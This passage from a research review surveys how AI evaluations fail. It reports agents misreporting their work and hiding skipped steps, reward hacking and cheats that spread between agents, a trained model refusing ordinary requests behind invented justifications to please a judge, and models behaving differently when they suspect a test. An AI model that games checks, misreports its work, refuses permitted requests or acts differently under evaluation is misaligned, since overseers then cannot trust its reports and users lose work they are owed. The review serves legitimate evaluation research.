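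The low share of wrong patches among those that passed on the DeepSWE leaderboard is good news for people who use such rankings, but it depends heavily on what counts as wrong. Of the 1,344 passing patches, 542 gave a different result from the reference fix on a requirement in the instructions. Two models both classified 47 of these as wrong, and a stricter review confirmed 12, found 20 harmless and left 15 undecided. Rajan treats the 12 as a minimum. Another audit, TestJack, rejected 43.5% of passing runs on the same benchmark. The two audits covered different models and used different rules, but the gap between their results may come mainly from which differences they counted as errors, since the 542 patches are 40% of those Rajan checked.

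Scores on exploitable tasks are also easy to misread. Sonnet 5.5 exploited 28 SWE-bench tasks in its first run. Across 134 public submissions to the benchmark, models solved those tasks 28.6 percentage points more often than other tasks of similar difficulty. This gap may be due to the tasks being easier to pass rather than to models benefiting from weak tests. Sonnet 5.5 had found a passing patch of any kind for only 32 tasks, including all 28. After Rajan allowed for this and combined three runs of the attack, only a modest effect remained.

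Some newer benchmarks were harder to pass with wrong work. Sonnet 5.5 attempted each task twice, once with the tests visible and once without, and its wrong work passed the tests on 9 of 112 DeepSWE tasks and 2 of 62 Terminal-Bench 4.1 tasks. Terminal-Bench-Science, whose graders check scientific results such as fitted parameters and reconstructed maps, was harder still. An agent was told to find weaknesses without reading the tests or tampering with the grading. It had up to an hour per task and passed none of the 61 tasks it finished.

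Rajan then tested the science graders without a language model. A program corrupted the reference results in known ways, for instance by adding noise, changing their scale or shuffling rows. Of 40 graders, 35 rejected every result that was off by clearly more than their stated precision. Four accepted results that were too far off, and one checked only the number of rows and the smallest value in each table, so it passed tables with other results missing. The agent had attempted the tasks for four of these five graders and failed them all, so its failures did not show that the graders would catch an honest mistake, such as a result that was wrong by a constant factor.

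### Passing tests and acceptable work

A patch can pass its tests and still be unacceptable to the project's maintainers. METR (2026), an organization that evaluates AI systems, asked four maintainers from three projects to review 296 patches that five models had written to solve problems in SWE-bench Verified. Of these patches, 265 had passed the tests. The maintainers did not know whether a person or a model had written each patch.

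Maintainers disagree about what is good enough, so METR also gave them 47 human-written fixes that the projects had already accepted. They approved 68% of these. METR divided each model's approval rate by this baseline, so a rate of 34% would become 50%. The adjusted approval rates were still, on average, 24.2 percentage points below the test pass rates. METR concluded that maintainers would reject roughly half of the patches that pass the tests.

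The share of passing patches that were wrong must be lower than the share maintainers rejected, because maintainers rejected some patches only for being verbose or ignoring the project's conventions. Others failed to solve the problem or broke other parts of the project. Claude Opus 4 passed the maintainers' review only slightly more often than its predecessor, but more of its failures involved only code quality.

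The review conditions could have moved the results in either direction. Models had one attempt and could not respond to comments, whereas human contributors usually revise their work. But METR also told maintainers not to penalize patches for lacking new tests, which favoured the models. The newest models in the study were GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, both well behind current ones. METR thinks better prompting could resolve many of the complaints.

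*Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark built by Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin. Open-source maintainers wrote the grading criteria for tasks from their own projects. Some criteria are blocking, meaning that a maintainer would refuse a patch that failed even one. Such a patch scores zero, and other patches earn a score based on all the criteria they meet.

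FrontierCode runs any tests an agent writes for its fix on the original faulty program, where they should fail. A test that passes there doesn't detect the bug. Other checks limit which files a patch may change. A language model also assesses qualities such as readability, so that part of the grade has the weaknesses of LLM judges.

Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0*, released in October 2026, has larger tasks and puts more weight on thoroughness. For example, if a task description mentions a bug in one part of a program and a related part has the same bug, the agent should fix both. Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest score at launch, 45.5%, followed by GPT-6 Astra with 42.8%. Opus 5.5 had scored 54.6% on the previous version, but both the tasks and the grading changed, so the drop can't be attributed to stricter criteria alone.

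In November, Anthropic reported a score of 49.1% for Claude Fable 5.2 in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*. Since no patch can score more than 100%, at least 49.1% of its attempts must have met every blocking criterion, but the score is not the percentage of patches that maintainers would accept.

A program can fail a blocking criterion and still give correct results. In an example from the first version, Claude Opus 4.8 had to send all warnings through a new function. It used the function for the first line of each long warning and printed the remaining lines the old way. The output was identical, so no test of it would detect the problem, but Lu and colleagues note that a later change to the function could send the two parts of a warning to different places.

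### Correct code that fails

Tests can also reject correct code. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task. They found that 59.4% of the tasks had serious faults in their tests or descriptions that made them extremely difficult or impossible to pass.

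In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required particular implementation details. One suite imported a function by a name that the description never mentioned, so a working solution that gave the function a different name failed. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description left out. One of these tasks came from a change that fixed three problems. Its tests covered all three, but the description mentioned only one.

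OpenAI audited tasks that a capable model often failed, and bad tests are one reason for failure, so the 59.4% does not apply to SWE-bench Verified as a whole. The faulty tasks make up about 16% of the full set of 500, which is a minimum because nobody audited the rest in this way. METR found far fewer wrongful rejections. Its maintainers reviewed 31 patches that had failed the tests, covering 27 problems, and found that the tests had rejected a valid patch on only one problem. The two findings are compatible because a patch that fails unfair tests can also be wrong.

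Tests that reject correct solutions can also favour models that have seen the answers. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had considered almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required a parameter that the task description did not clearly specify, and the model's reasoning showed that it remembered the parameter from the project's later release notes. An equally skilled model that had not seen those notes would probably have failed.

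OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, on which the best pass rate rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. It withdrew the recommendation in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, after estimating that about 30% of those tasks were broken too. Some tests were too strict and others too weak. Human engineers judged that the tests covered too little in 9.4% of the tasks, compared with 4.1% in a review led by AI agents. If agents tend to overlook missing tests, developers who use agents to audit a benchmark may underestimate how much wrong code it accepts.

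Adding tests to catch wrong code can also lead to more correct code being rejected. When Rajan had a language model write tests to block the exploits from the audit, 65 of the 105 tests that ran properly rejected the reference fix. An LLM judge was little help in choosing among them. Of its claims that a test blocked an exploit, 61 could be checked by running the tests, and only 31 of those were right. In one set of repairs, the judge reported that seven of eight exploitable tasks were fixed, but running the tests confirmed only one.

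The repairs became more reliable once Rajan kept only tests that the reference patch passed and the wrong patch failed. This produced usable tests for 290 of 324 wrong patches in the SWE-smith data. However, each test is only known to separate those two patches, and it might reject a different correct solution.

Engineers spent 404 hours making a second version of SWE-bench Pro, repairing or removing 480 of the original 731 tasks. Rajan looked for wrong patches that would pass the tests on 100 tasks from the second version, and found them for 23. For another 35, a patch passed but it was unclear from the audit whether the patch was right.

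## Summaries and answers that persuade a judge

A summary can be clear but wrong, and nobody can tell whether it is faithful without reading the original. People usually ask for a summary to avoid that reading. References and programs are easier to check, because a reader can look up a reference in seconds and a computer can run a program.

In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020), two of the paper's models summarized a news article about an airline that had removed a family with a crying toddler from a plane. One summary ended with the claim that the incident "was later determined to have been justified". The other stated that the airline had called its action justified. The rater gave both summaries 7 out of 7 for coherence, but gave the first 4 for accuracy and the second 7, probably because only the airline had called the removal justified.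 Someone who had not seen the article would have had no reason to doubt the first summary.

Stiennon and colleagues consider such errors easy to notice because one only has to read the article. A user can do that for any single summary, but one who read every article would not need the summaries. Answers to questions about long documents have the same problem, and much of the evidence concerns such answers.

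### When the score stops tracking preference

Stiennon and colleagues trained models to summarize Reddit posts in fewer than 48 tokens, the words and word fragments that language models process. They judged a summary by how faithfully it conveyed the post to someone who read only the summary. They used RLHF, with a reward model trained on hired labelers' choices between pairs of summaries.

In moderation, training on human feedback worked. People preferred the summaries of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way to those the posters had written 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model ten times as large trained only by imitation. Labelers also rated the feedback-trained models higher for accuracy. The posts were short, and the researchers trained the labelers and monitored their agreement throughout. They had reason to be careful, since an earlier project had produced summaries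 that its labelers rated highly but its researchers thought fairly poor.

To find out how far they could optimize against a reward model, researchers trained several summarizers against an early version of it, with progressively weaker penalties for moving away from the starting model. Labelers then compared the results with human-written summaries. Quality rose at first and then fell, while the reward model kept predicting improvement. With enough training, its predictions were negatively correlated with the labelers' preferences.

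The worst summaries were close to gibberish. The summary of a post about a landlord who had not repaired a fridge contained the phrase "despite tried reasonable compromise offer???". The same phrase appeared in summaries of posts about a roommate's rent and a colleague at work. Any reader would have rejected these summaries at a glance, so they are evidence that the reward model's judgments differed from people's, but not that people's judgments were wrong.

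The larger reward model was good at detecting when the researchers had swapped the roles of the people in a summary, scoring the original higher 97.2% of the time. But when labelers improved a summary by making it shorter, the model scored the improved version higher only 62.6% of the time, while people preferred it 76.4% of the time. A bias of this size toward longer summaries does little harm when the reward model compares ordinary summaries, but training can produce summaries that exploit it.

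### Measuring the decline

Tracing this curve precisely would have taken a very large number of human judgements, so in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Leo Gao and two colleagues at OpenAI used a model in place of people. They had a 6-billion-parameter "gold" reward model label 100,000 pairs of answers, and trained smaller reward models on most of those labels. They then optimized answers for the smaller models' scores and treated the gold model's score as the true quality.

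Two formulas fitted the results. For best-of-N sampling,

*R*(*d*) = *d*(*α* − *βd*)

and for reinforcement learning,

*R*(*d*) = *d*(*α* − *β* log *d*)

*R* is the improvement in the gold score over the starting model, in standard deviations. The distance *d* is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the output distribution has moved from the starting model's. The coefficient *α* sets how fast quality rises with distance, and *β* sets how strongly further optimization reduces it. Both coefficients depend on the reward model's size and training data, and they differ between the two methods.

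For best-of-N sampling, the KL divergence is log N − (N − 1)/N. With 100 candidates it is 4.61 − 0.99 = 3.62, so *d* is 1.90. With invented values of 1 for *α* and 0.25 for *β*, *R* = 1.90 × (1 − 0.25 × 1.90) = 1.00. The same calculation gives the other rows.

| Candidates | Distance *d* | Gold score *R* |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| 100 | 1.90 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
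| 60,000 | 3.16 | 0.66 |

Quality peaks at *d* = *α*/(2*β*), which corresponds to about 150 candidates here. The best of 60,000 candidates is hardly better than the best of four, although the smaller reward model scores it much higher.

Gao's team chose the best-of-N formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 candidates, and it correctly predicted results for up to 60,000. Larger reward models and more labels led to better gold scores. A penalty for moving away from the starting model had the same effect as stopping earlier, so it did not improve quality at a given distance from that model. The team warned that this finding might depend on their settings.

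Collecting fresh labels during training should help more. If a developer covers the same distance in *k* equal stages and trains a new reward model at each one, the reinforcement learning formula predicts an extra gain of *βd* log *k*, under some simplifying assumptions. Fresh labels can correct a reward model that disagrees with the labelers, but not labelers who are mistaken. Gao's team says the main limitation of the experiment is that it cannot reproduce such mistakes, because the gold model is right by definition, while people may choose answers that only appear to be what they wanted.

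Later studies have extended the curve, but this limitation remains. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the reinforcement learning formula also fits methods that train on preferences directly, without a separate reward model. The study used GPT-4's preferences in place of the gold score.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, examined how much optimization a given amount of preference data can support. They find that the achievable gain grows roughly as

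√min(log *M*, *K*)

where *M* is the number of comparisons and *K* is the KL divergence the developer allows. Once *K* exceeds log *M*, more optimization brings no further gain and may do harm. Because of the logarithm, a developer who wants to double *K* has to roughly square the number of comparisons, for example from a thousand to a million. The formula fitted their experiments very closely, but a 70-billion-parameter reward model again supplied the true scores.

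### Judges that respond to style

A process reward model can give high scores to wrong solutions, even though it scores each step, which should make it harder to fool than a model that rates the whole answer. In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model on problems from AIME, a difficult mathematics competition, with a process reward model's score as the only reward. With Skywork-1.5B as the reward model, the reward rose from about 0.1 to over 0.8, while accuracy never exceeded about 4%.

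Tiwari and colleagues then rephrased the trained model's solutions to a new set of problems without changing the mathematics. The average score was 0.246 before training, 0.641 after training, and 0.472 after rephrasing. Rephrasing removed 43% of the gain (0.169 of 0.395 points), so that part came from wording. They attribute the rest to content, but the remaining gain is weak evidence of better reasoning because the model solved almost nothing during training. Rephrasing may also have left other superficial features unchanged, such as the number of steps.

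The problems were probably too hard for such a small model, so it could rarely earn a reward by solving them. A model that could solve more of them might have relied less on style.

Testing a judge on fixed examples did little to predict what would happen in training. Another judge, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, gave rephrased solutions almost the same scores as the originals. It also resisted a search for text that would raise the score of a wrong solution. But a model trained against it soon got a perfect reward with a single sentence saying it would solve the problem step by step. The sentence contained no mistakes, and this judge penalizes mistakes rather than lack of progress.

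In *EST-PRM*, Shihab, Afrin and colleagues (2026) found a weakness in Qwen2.5-Math-PRM without any training. They altered 4,687 solutions in ways that should not change whether the steps were correct. Of the five judges they tested, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM was the most affected by an alteration they call step inflation, with an inflation rate of 47.6%.

We might expect judges that reason before giving a score to resist such tricks. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained smaller models to imitate the scores of a gold judge, the 120-billion-parameter model gpt-oss-120b. Some of these smaller judges wrote out their reasoning before scoring, and others scored immediately. The team then trained three language models to earn high scores from the smaller judges.

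The judges that scored immediately gave scores that approached the maximum of 9 while the gold judge's scores fell. This happened with judges of every size from 1.7 to 14 billion parameters, though it happened later with larger ones.

With reasoning judges, the gold judge's scores rose as well, sharply so after about 700 to 1,000 training steps. But when the researchers read outputs from one trained model, Llama-3.1-8B, they found that it was refusing ordinary requests, including one for an essay about good habits, and surrounding each refusal with invented justifications that persuaded the judge. All of the more than 100 outputs they inspected followed this pattern, which the scores alone did not reveal.

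The trick also worked on a judge that was not used in training. On the creative writing part of the Arena-Hard benchmark, where GPT-4.1 compares answers, the model scored 89.6%, ahead of Gemini 2.5 at 85.2%. Rewriting the gold judge's instructions to warn it about the trick did not help. All these judges are now old, and newer ones may be harder to fool this way.

Beforehand, the two kinds of small judge had agreed with the gold judge to a similar degree. The largest judge without reasoning scored 87.8 and the largest with reasoning scored 89.3, where 100 is perfect agreement. Models trained with the reasoning judges got high scores from the gold judge only if those judges had learned from its written reasoning as well as its verdicts. The reasoning judges may have learned the gold judge's errors along with its standards, in which case a model that learned to exploit those errors in the small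 judge would also have learned to exploit them in the gold judge. Experiments that use a gold model cannot detect errors of this kind, because the gold model scores them as successes.

Giving a judge a list of criteria does not fully solve the problem. Gupta and Joshi describe a study in which a weak judge used such a list to score medical answers. Of the criteria the judge newly credited during training, the share that the answers did not meet rose from 39% to 65%. A stronger judge applied the criteria more accurately and avoided this trend, but judges without the criteria still preferred the original model's answers on 78.4% of prompts, because the criteria left out some of what made an answer good.

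### Whether people are fooled too

Errors that people miss are more worrying than gibberish or needless refusals, which a person would notice immediately. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) used human evaluators on two tasks to test whether training produces such errors.

The first task used QuALITY, a set of questions about passages of around 5,000 tokens. The model chose between two answers and wrote an argument for its choice. Thirty-five evaluators, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, had three minutes per question to decide which answer was correct. They could see the passage, but most people would have needed about 15 minutes to read it all. The correct answers came from groups of three to five people who worked without a time limit.

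The second task used APPS, a set of difficult programming problems. Ten computer science and electronic engineering students had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and they could write and run their own tests. A program counted as correct if it passed all the benchmark's tests for that problem, an average of 34.

Wen and colleagues trained 7-billion-parameter models with three rewards. For QuALITY, they used two reward models. The task-specific one was based on people's ratings of similar arguments, and the general one was based on the preferences of visitors to a website that compares chatbots. For APPS, a program earned the reward if it passed the two simplest tests. A pilot study had found that people typically checked a program with two or three simple tests of their own.

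The evaluators then judged answers to 250 questions from each dataset, without knowing whether an answer came from the model before or after training. The false-accept rate covers only questions that both versions got wrong.

| Task and reward | Change in approval | Wrong answers accepted | All judgements that were mistaken |
|---|---|---|---|
| QuALITY, task-specific reward model | +6.0 points | 41.0% → 65.1% | 42.9% → 58.5% |
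| QuALITY, general reward model | +9.4 points | 46.7% → 70.2% | 40.8% → 48.2% |
| APPS, two simplest tests | +14.3 points | 29.6% → 47.9% | 31.3% → 45.7% |

Approval rose in all three cases, but the models were correct barely more often. The rate of false accepts rose by 24.1 percentage points with the task-specific reward model and by 18.3 points on the programs. In the first case, evaluators ended up wrong more than half the time.

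The evaluators were no less careful after the model was trained. They used the full three minutes on QuALITY both before and after training, and they spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests for them. Most evaluators did worse with the trained model, so the result does not depend on a few people who were easily fooled.

The models' errors were harder to see after training. The earlier model sometimes invented irrelevant evidence, or argued for one answer and then chose the other. The trained model still invented evidence, but its arguments were more consistent and the evidence included plausible statistics. The trained model's programs were more tangled, so evaluators relied on their own tests, and wrong programs often passed all of them. In one example, a program that passed all of the evaluator's tests passed only 26.8% of the benchmark's tests.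 The earlier model's program passed 58.3% but was easier to recognize as wrong.

Wen and colleagues also trained models with actual correctness as the reward. Those models became more accurate, and their wrong answers misled people far less often. This suggests that the flawed rewards, not reinforcement learning alone, caused the problem.

### The missing story

Aaryan Chandna, Lukas Fluri and Micah Carroll had planned to build on this experiment but ended up questioning it in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, published in the blogpost track of ICLR 2026.

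They first reproduced the training result for QuALITY with the general reward model, in which the reward rose and accuracy fell slightly. But their trained models chose the same letter about 98% of the time, whatever the question. This odd behaviour led them to examine the original code.

The code cut each story off after 482 tokens, about a tenth of the average length. Chandna and colleagues had GPT-4o check the shortened stories, and it judged that 86% to 88% of them lacked enough information to settle the question. The reward model received only the question, the two answers and the model's argument, without any of the story. So the model usually could not work out the right answer and the reward model could not recognize it, but training could still reward a persuasive argument.

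The researchers repeated the training but gave both models the full story. They also replaced Llama 2 with Llama 3.1, which can process longer texts, and had the model give its reasoning before its answer. In the original experiment, accuracy had gone from about 52% to about 50%. This time it rose from 49% to 72%, and the reward rose too, so the reward hacking had disappeared.

In a further run, Chandna and colleagues kept the new model and prompt but removed the stories again. Accuracy stayed close to chance, which is strong evidence that the missing text had prevented the model from learning the task. But the hacking did not return, even though elsewhere in the article they attribute it entirely to the missing text. The change of model or prompt must also have mattered, and they did not test the two separately.

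They define hacking as reward rising while accuracy falls. By that definition, a model whose reward rises while its accuracy stays at chance is not hacking. But it is close to what worried Wen and colleagues, who found that approval rose with almost no change in correctness.

The reexamination has other limits. It reran only one of the three settings, and not the one behind the 24.1-point rise, although the task-specific reward model also had no access to the story. It also didn't include human evaluators, so it is unknown how convincing the corrected model's remaining errors would be. If people accepted 70% of its 28 wrong answers in every 100, they would accept about 20. A model with 49% accuracy gives 51 wrong answers in every 100, and if people accepted 47% of those, they would accept about 24. People could therefore accept fewer wrong answers overall from the corrected model even if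 each remaining error were much harder to catch.

For the programming task, Chandna and colleagues found that the code had cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens. The limit may have encouraged dense programs that are hard to read. They did not rerun this task, so the size of that effect is unknown.

The original team defended both choices. They said that many developers shorten texts during training because they lack the computing power for long ones. They withheld the story from the reward model to imitate people who have no time to check a long document, and they pointed out that judges in earlier research had not seen the whole story either. Chandna and colleagues answer that those judges had other information to help them, and that the original paper mentioned neither choice.

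The team's defence is much stronger for using judges who lack the source than for training a model on questions it has no means of answering. Few developers would knowingly train a model that way, but judges often lack the source, for instance when users rate a summary of a document they have not read. An experiment with such a judge is informative, provided that readers know the judge lacked the source.

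The reexamination did not challenge the measurements of human judgement, so they still stand. A model trained to persuade a judge who lacked the source also became better at persuading hurried people who had it. The programming result probably holds up better than the QuALITY results, since a reward based on two easy tests would favour programs that pass easy tests even if the descriptions were not cut off.

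The claim that ordinary RLHF teaches models to mislead people has much less support than it seemed to in 2024. In the one corrected setting, where the model could do the task and the reward model could see the story, training mostly taught the model to answer correctly. Stiennon and colleagues had a similar result. Their labelers could easily read a whole Reddit post, and the model's summaries became more accurate.

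Neither Wen and colleagues nor Chandna and colleagues studied summaries, so applying their results to summaries of long reports takes some extrapolation. A model summarizing a long report can usually read all of it, as in the corrected experiment, but the person rating the summary may have read very little of the report, as in the original experiment. Neither experiment tested that combination with human raters.

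## Agents that overstate their own work

An AI agent that finishes a long task usually writes a report summarizing the files it changed, the commands it ran and the errors they produced. Checking the work itself can take hours, so the person who assigned the task often reads only the report. Their decision to accept the work then depends more on the report than on the work.

An agent can pass this kind of check by doing the whole task, or by doing part of it and describing that part well. A reader may notice a false statement and look it up, but nothing on the page shows that a step was skipped.

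### One user's experience

In April 2026, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research described agents that claimed to have finished large tasks after skipping the harder parts, especially parts that a program could not easily test. The agents often reported long lists of completed steps, sometimes with check marks, and mentioned the gaps vaguely or not at all.

In one case, Greenblatt asked Claude Opus 4.5 to convert a program to asynchronous code, which lets a program do other work while it waits, for example for a server to reply. He also wanted to be able to interrupt the program at various points. The model wrote a plan that included the conversion and some testing. It then added asynchronous versions of most functions, but it left the program using the old ones, added no way to interrupt it and tested nothing.

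| Check | Result |
|---|---|
| Run the existing tests | They passed, because they still ran the old code |
| Read the agent's report | It described an "additive approach" that kept the old functions for compatibility |
| Ask the agent how the code worked | It did not mention the missing parts |
| Try the program | It did not work properly |
| Ask whether the agent had really done the conversion | It answered that it had not |

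The phrase "additive approach" was accurate, but it made an unfinished job sound like a design decision. When Greenblatt told the model to remove the old functions, it only partly removed them and again did not mention what was left. He suggests it may have avoided changing tests that used the old functions because training had punished such changes as cheating.

Other agents failed to report problems that were in plain view. One set up new computers with a script that printed errors, then reported that the job was done. Another wrote questions that were supposed to take several steps to answer, but the questions included the answer to a middle step. When Greenblatt asked to see some of them, the agent showed a neatly formatted sample without comment. When he asked whether it noticed any issues, it identified the fault immediately.

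Greenblatt also had other models review the agents' work. The reviewers did better when he told them to distrust existing write-ups and named the kind of cheating to look for. Some write-ups still persuaded reviewers that an agent had achieved something it hadn't, occasionally even when the reviewer was looking for that exact trick. Agents that launched their own reviewers sometimes gave them instructions that led to milder reviews. Reviewers' ratings could also be a poor measure of progress, because runs in which agents cheated achieved less but looked better.

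Greenblatt tentatively calls the pattern "apparent-success-seeking", a fairly general tendency to appear to have done well, even at the expense of other aims. He thinks it consists mostly of habits that scored well in training, and he blames the way developers grade tasks that are hard to check. He does not test this explanation, and some of his observations may have other causes. For example, Opus 4.5 often stopped just before it ran out of context, the amount of text a model can handle at once. It may have learned to finish before reaching that limit, which could explain why it stopped early but not why it failed to say so.

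The essay is one user's account, based mainly on Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, and Anthropic has since released several newer models. Greenblatt often gives agents very difficult tasks and lets them run unsupervised for a long time. He expects these problems to be much rarer in ordinary programming, where the user works closely with the model. For tasks that push future models equally hard, he estimated about a 70% chance that this exact behavior would be greatly reduced within a year and about a 45% chance that it would almost disappear. But he thought something similar would very likely persist on tasks where experts often disagree and checking the work may be little easier than doing it.

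### What tests have found

Impossible tasks are useful for measuring false reports, because any claim to have completed one is wrong. But rates such as the 29% that Bowkis and colleagues cite for GPT-5.5 depend on what researchers count as deception. Apollo Research's *Apollo's GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI's system card)* reports that, for an earlier model, a stricter definition cut the rate of covert behavior on an impossible coding task from 57% to 2.1%. Inferring a trend from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5 would therefore be unwise without knowing that the definitions matched.

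Agents given a possible but very hard task misled readers mostly by leaving things out. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an experiment by the research group Epoch AI, in which GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each had 3,000 hours of processor time to invent a better way to train a language model. The researchers compared the models' results with a recent human invention that neither model had seen. Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain after the researchers adjusted for how much Sol's method slowed training. Fable achieved no improvement.

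When they struggled to make progress, both agents repeated nearly identical training runs, which gave them more chances of a lucky score. Fable described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of the trained model). Because of the optimizer's curse, the best of ten runs of a useless method would score about 1.5 standard deviations too high on average. A reader who knows about the reruns can allow for this, but Fable's report mentioned them only in passing and for some of the measures, and Sol's omitted them.

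Both reports also described their methods in detail and implied that the methods were new and useful. But the methods did little and, as the models' own reasoning showed, drew on existing work. Owen and Bye do not consider the reports directly untrue. They found similar omissions by a newer model, GPT-6 Astra, which seemed to have memorized the human method. Astra based its entry on that method without naming it, although it had searched the provided code for the method's abbreviation.

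Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, found more honest reporting. They gave Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished research papers, with six days and $3,000 worth of model use for each. Researchers who had written the original papers reviewed the agents' papers and rejected both. But the team read the logs and code and found no evidence that the agents had hidden or misrepresented experiments to support a better conclusion.

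The agents started with attractive claims and dropped them when the evidence contradicted them. In one run, a new result seemed to overturn a disappointing finding, but the agent checked the statistics and found an error. Five times, a subagent (an agent that handles part of a task for another agent) invented or misrepresented a result. The main agent had instructions to double-check subagents' work, and it caught all five. At the original deadline, the agents reported that their own reviewer still rated the papers below the standard for acceptance.

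Even these reports had faults that could mislead a reader. Both agents cited favorable reviews that their most lenient AI reviewing tool had given early drafts, although the other tools were much more critical. One agent was supposed to find a way to detect when new data differed from the data a model was suited to. It tried a few signals from inside the model, then overstated its failure by concluding that no such signal would work. The human reviewer called this conclusion "a huge leap". The other paper contained so many qualifications that its reviewer had trouble telling what the agent had done.

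The two studies probably reached different conclusions partly because their agents had different tasks. The choice of model cannot fully explain the difference, because GPT-5.6 Sol left out its reruns in Epoch AI's test but registered its hypotheses and reported a negative finding when Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of their tasks with it. Epoch AI's agents had a score to beat, and reruns could raise their own scores. The agents writing papers had no single score to raise and were repeatedly criticized for unsupported claims. This explanation is only a guess, because both studies had so few runs.

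### When other agents rely on the record

Agents increasingly work in teams, where one agent's account of its work becomes another's starting point. Greenblatt describes asking a model to merge several approaches to a problem. It didn't mention that one of them got its good results by cheating, so he wasted time having it improve the combination. When he asked, the model immediately told him about the cheating.

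Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, tested what happens when agents can see that a check has accepted a teammate's cheat. Each agent worked on a programming problem with one faulty test. The agent could pass that test only by cheating, which its instructions forbade. It could instead report the fault or submit correct code that failed the test. Before submitting, agents could open a record of their teammates' code that showed whether each submission had been accepted.

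Only 4% of agents cheated when the record contained only honest work, compared with 94% when it contained an accepted cheat. In one experiment, adding a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance reduced cheating from 96% to 68%.

Catching the cheat did not fully stop cheating from spreading, because other agents could still read the code. An AI reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats, yet 34% of the agents who then saw the cheats also cheated. Vaid suggests that agents treat acceptance as permission, and that the code also shows them a method that works. A warning from an honest teammate helped much more if it came before acceptance. After a warning, 20% of agents cheated when the record showed the cheat without a label, compared with 82% when the record labeled it as accepted.

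These experiments measured cheating rather than false reporting, and most of them used one model, GPT-5.6 Luna. Vaid also planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, so they do not show how often a first cheat would arise in ordinary teams. Cheating did not always spread. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. In networks of 256 agents, where cheating had spread on the first problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule on the second.

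### Signs of improvement

Developers publish system cards with new models to describe their own tests. The June 2026 card for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 seems to show a large improvement. According to the card, as reported in Digital Applied's *Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5* (2026), Fable 5 gave dishonest summaries of coding work 4.6% of the time, compared with 65.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Sonnet is a cheaper line of models, so part of the gap may reflect a difference in general ability.

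*Mythos 5 Failure Log* (2026), which covers the card's account of 886 real sessions at Anthropic, reports that Mythos 5 sometimes skipped checks that would have taken almost no effort and presented guesses as facts. In November, Anthropic reported that testers found Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 clearer than earlier versions. Clearer reports could make gaps easier to find, but could also make incomplete work more convincing.

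Low rates in tests may not carry over to ordinary use if a model behaves better when it suspects a test. A LessWrong post by cheema (2026), *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cites the card for Mythos 5.2. In 43% of the transcripts from Anthropic's automated audit, the model's internal activity suggested that awareness of being tested had shaped a substantive choice. The figure for Mythos 5.1 was 35%. Because Anthropic says little about how that awareness changed the model's behavior, cheema objects, readers can't tell whether the test results are too favorable.

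Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* quotes the argument that detecting and disclosing GPT-5.6's cheating is a good sign that OpenAI can catch serious problems. That argument is reasonable but limited, because the cases testers caught may differ from those they missed.

### Mistake, habit or deception

A misleading report can have several causes, and readers can rarely tell which from the report alone. The table lists evidence that would help distinguish them.

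| Cause | What the agent did | Evidence that would point to it |
|---|---|---|
| Honest mistake | Relied on wrong information or misread the result | Its errors make the work look worse about as often as better, and it corrects them when it gets the right information |
| Guess | Stated something it had not checked | The log contains no step that could have established the claim, and the answer changes between runs |
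| Learned habit | Used a style of reporting that training had rewarded | The style became more common during training and appears even where it gains nothing, and the agent admits gaps when asked directly |
| Reward hacking | Pursued the score instead of the task | The log contains steps that help only the score, and the agent drops them when the scoring changes |
| Deliberate deception | Had the correct information and misstated it so that the reader would believe something false | The agent keeps to its story when asked directly, hides evidence, or changes its account according to what the reader can check |

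The causes can overlap. A model may learn through reward hacking in training that confident reports earn high scores, then keep writing them out of habit for users who give no score.

Greenblatt found that agents typically admitted gaps at once when he asked whether they had completed the instructions. This is evidence against deliberate deception, since an agent trying to deceive him would have had reason to keep up the story. It also makes a simple mistake less likely, because the agent could recognize the gap. But a direct question may prompt a new check, so the admission does not show that the agent knew about the gap when it wrote the report. The failed setup script is better evidence of what the agent knew, because the errors appeared before it reported success.

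He required agents to output a sentence stating that they had thoroughly completed the task before they could stop, and they sometimes did so when it was false. He calls this a lie, although he writes elsewhere in the essay that he has not seen clear and obviously intentional lying. The agents may have treated the sentence as a requirement for stopping rather than a claim about their work, which would be closer to reward hacking.

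The best evidence that the habit is learned comes from an experiment in Anthropic's Mythos 5 card. Researchers identified patterns in the model's internal activity associated with being graded, then suppressed them during coding tasks like those used in training. The model became less likely to say it had followed the user's instructions, draw attention to its own good conduct, or flag minor decisions as judgment calls. Its scores fell, although its code changed little.

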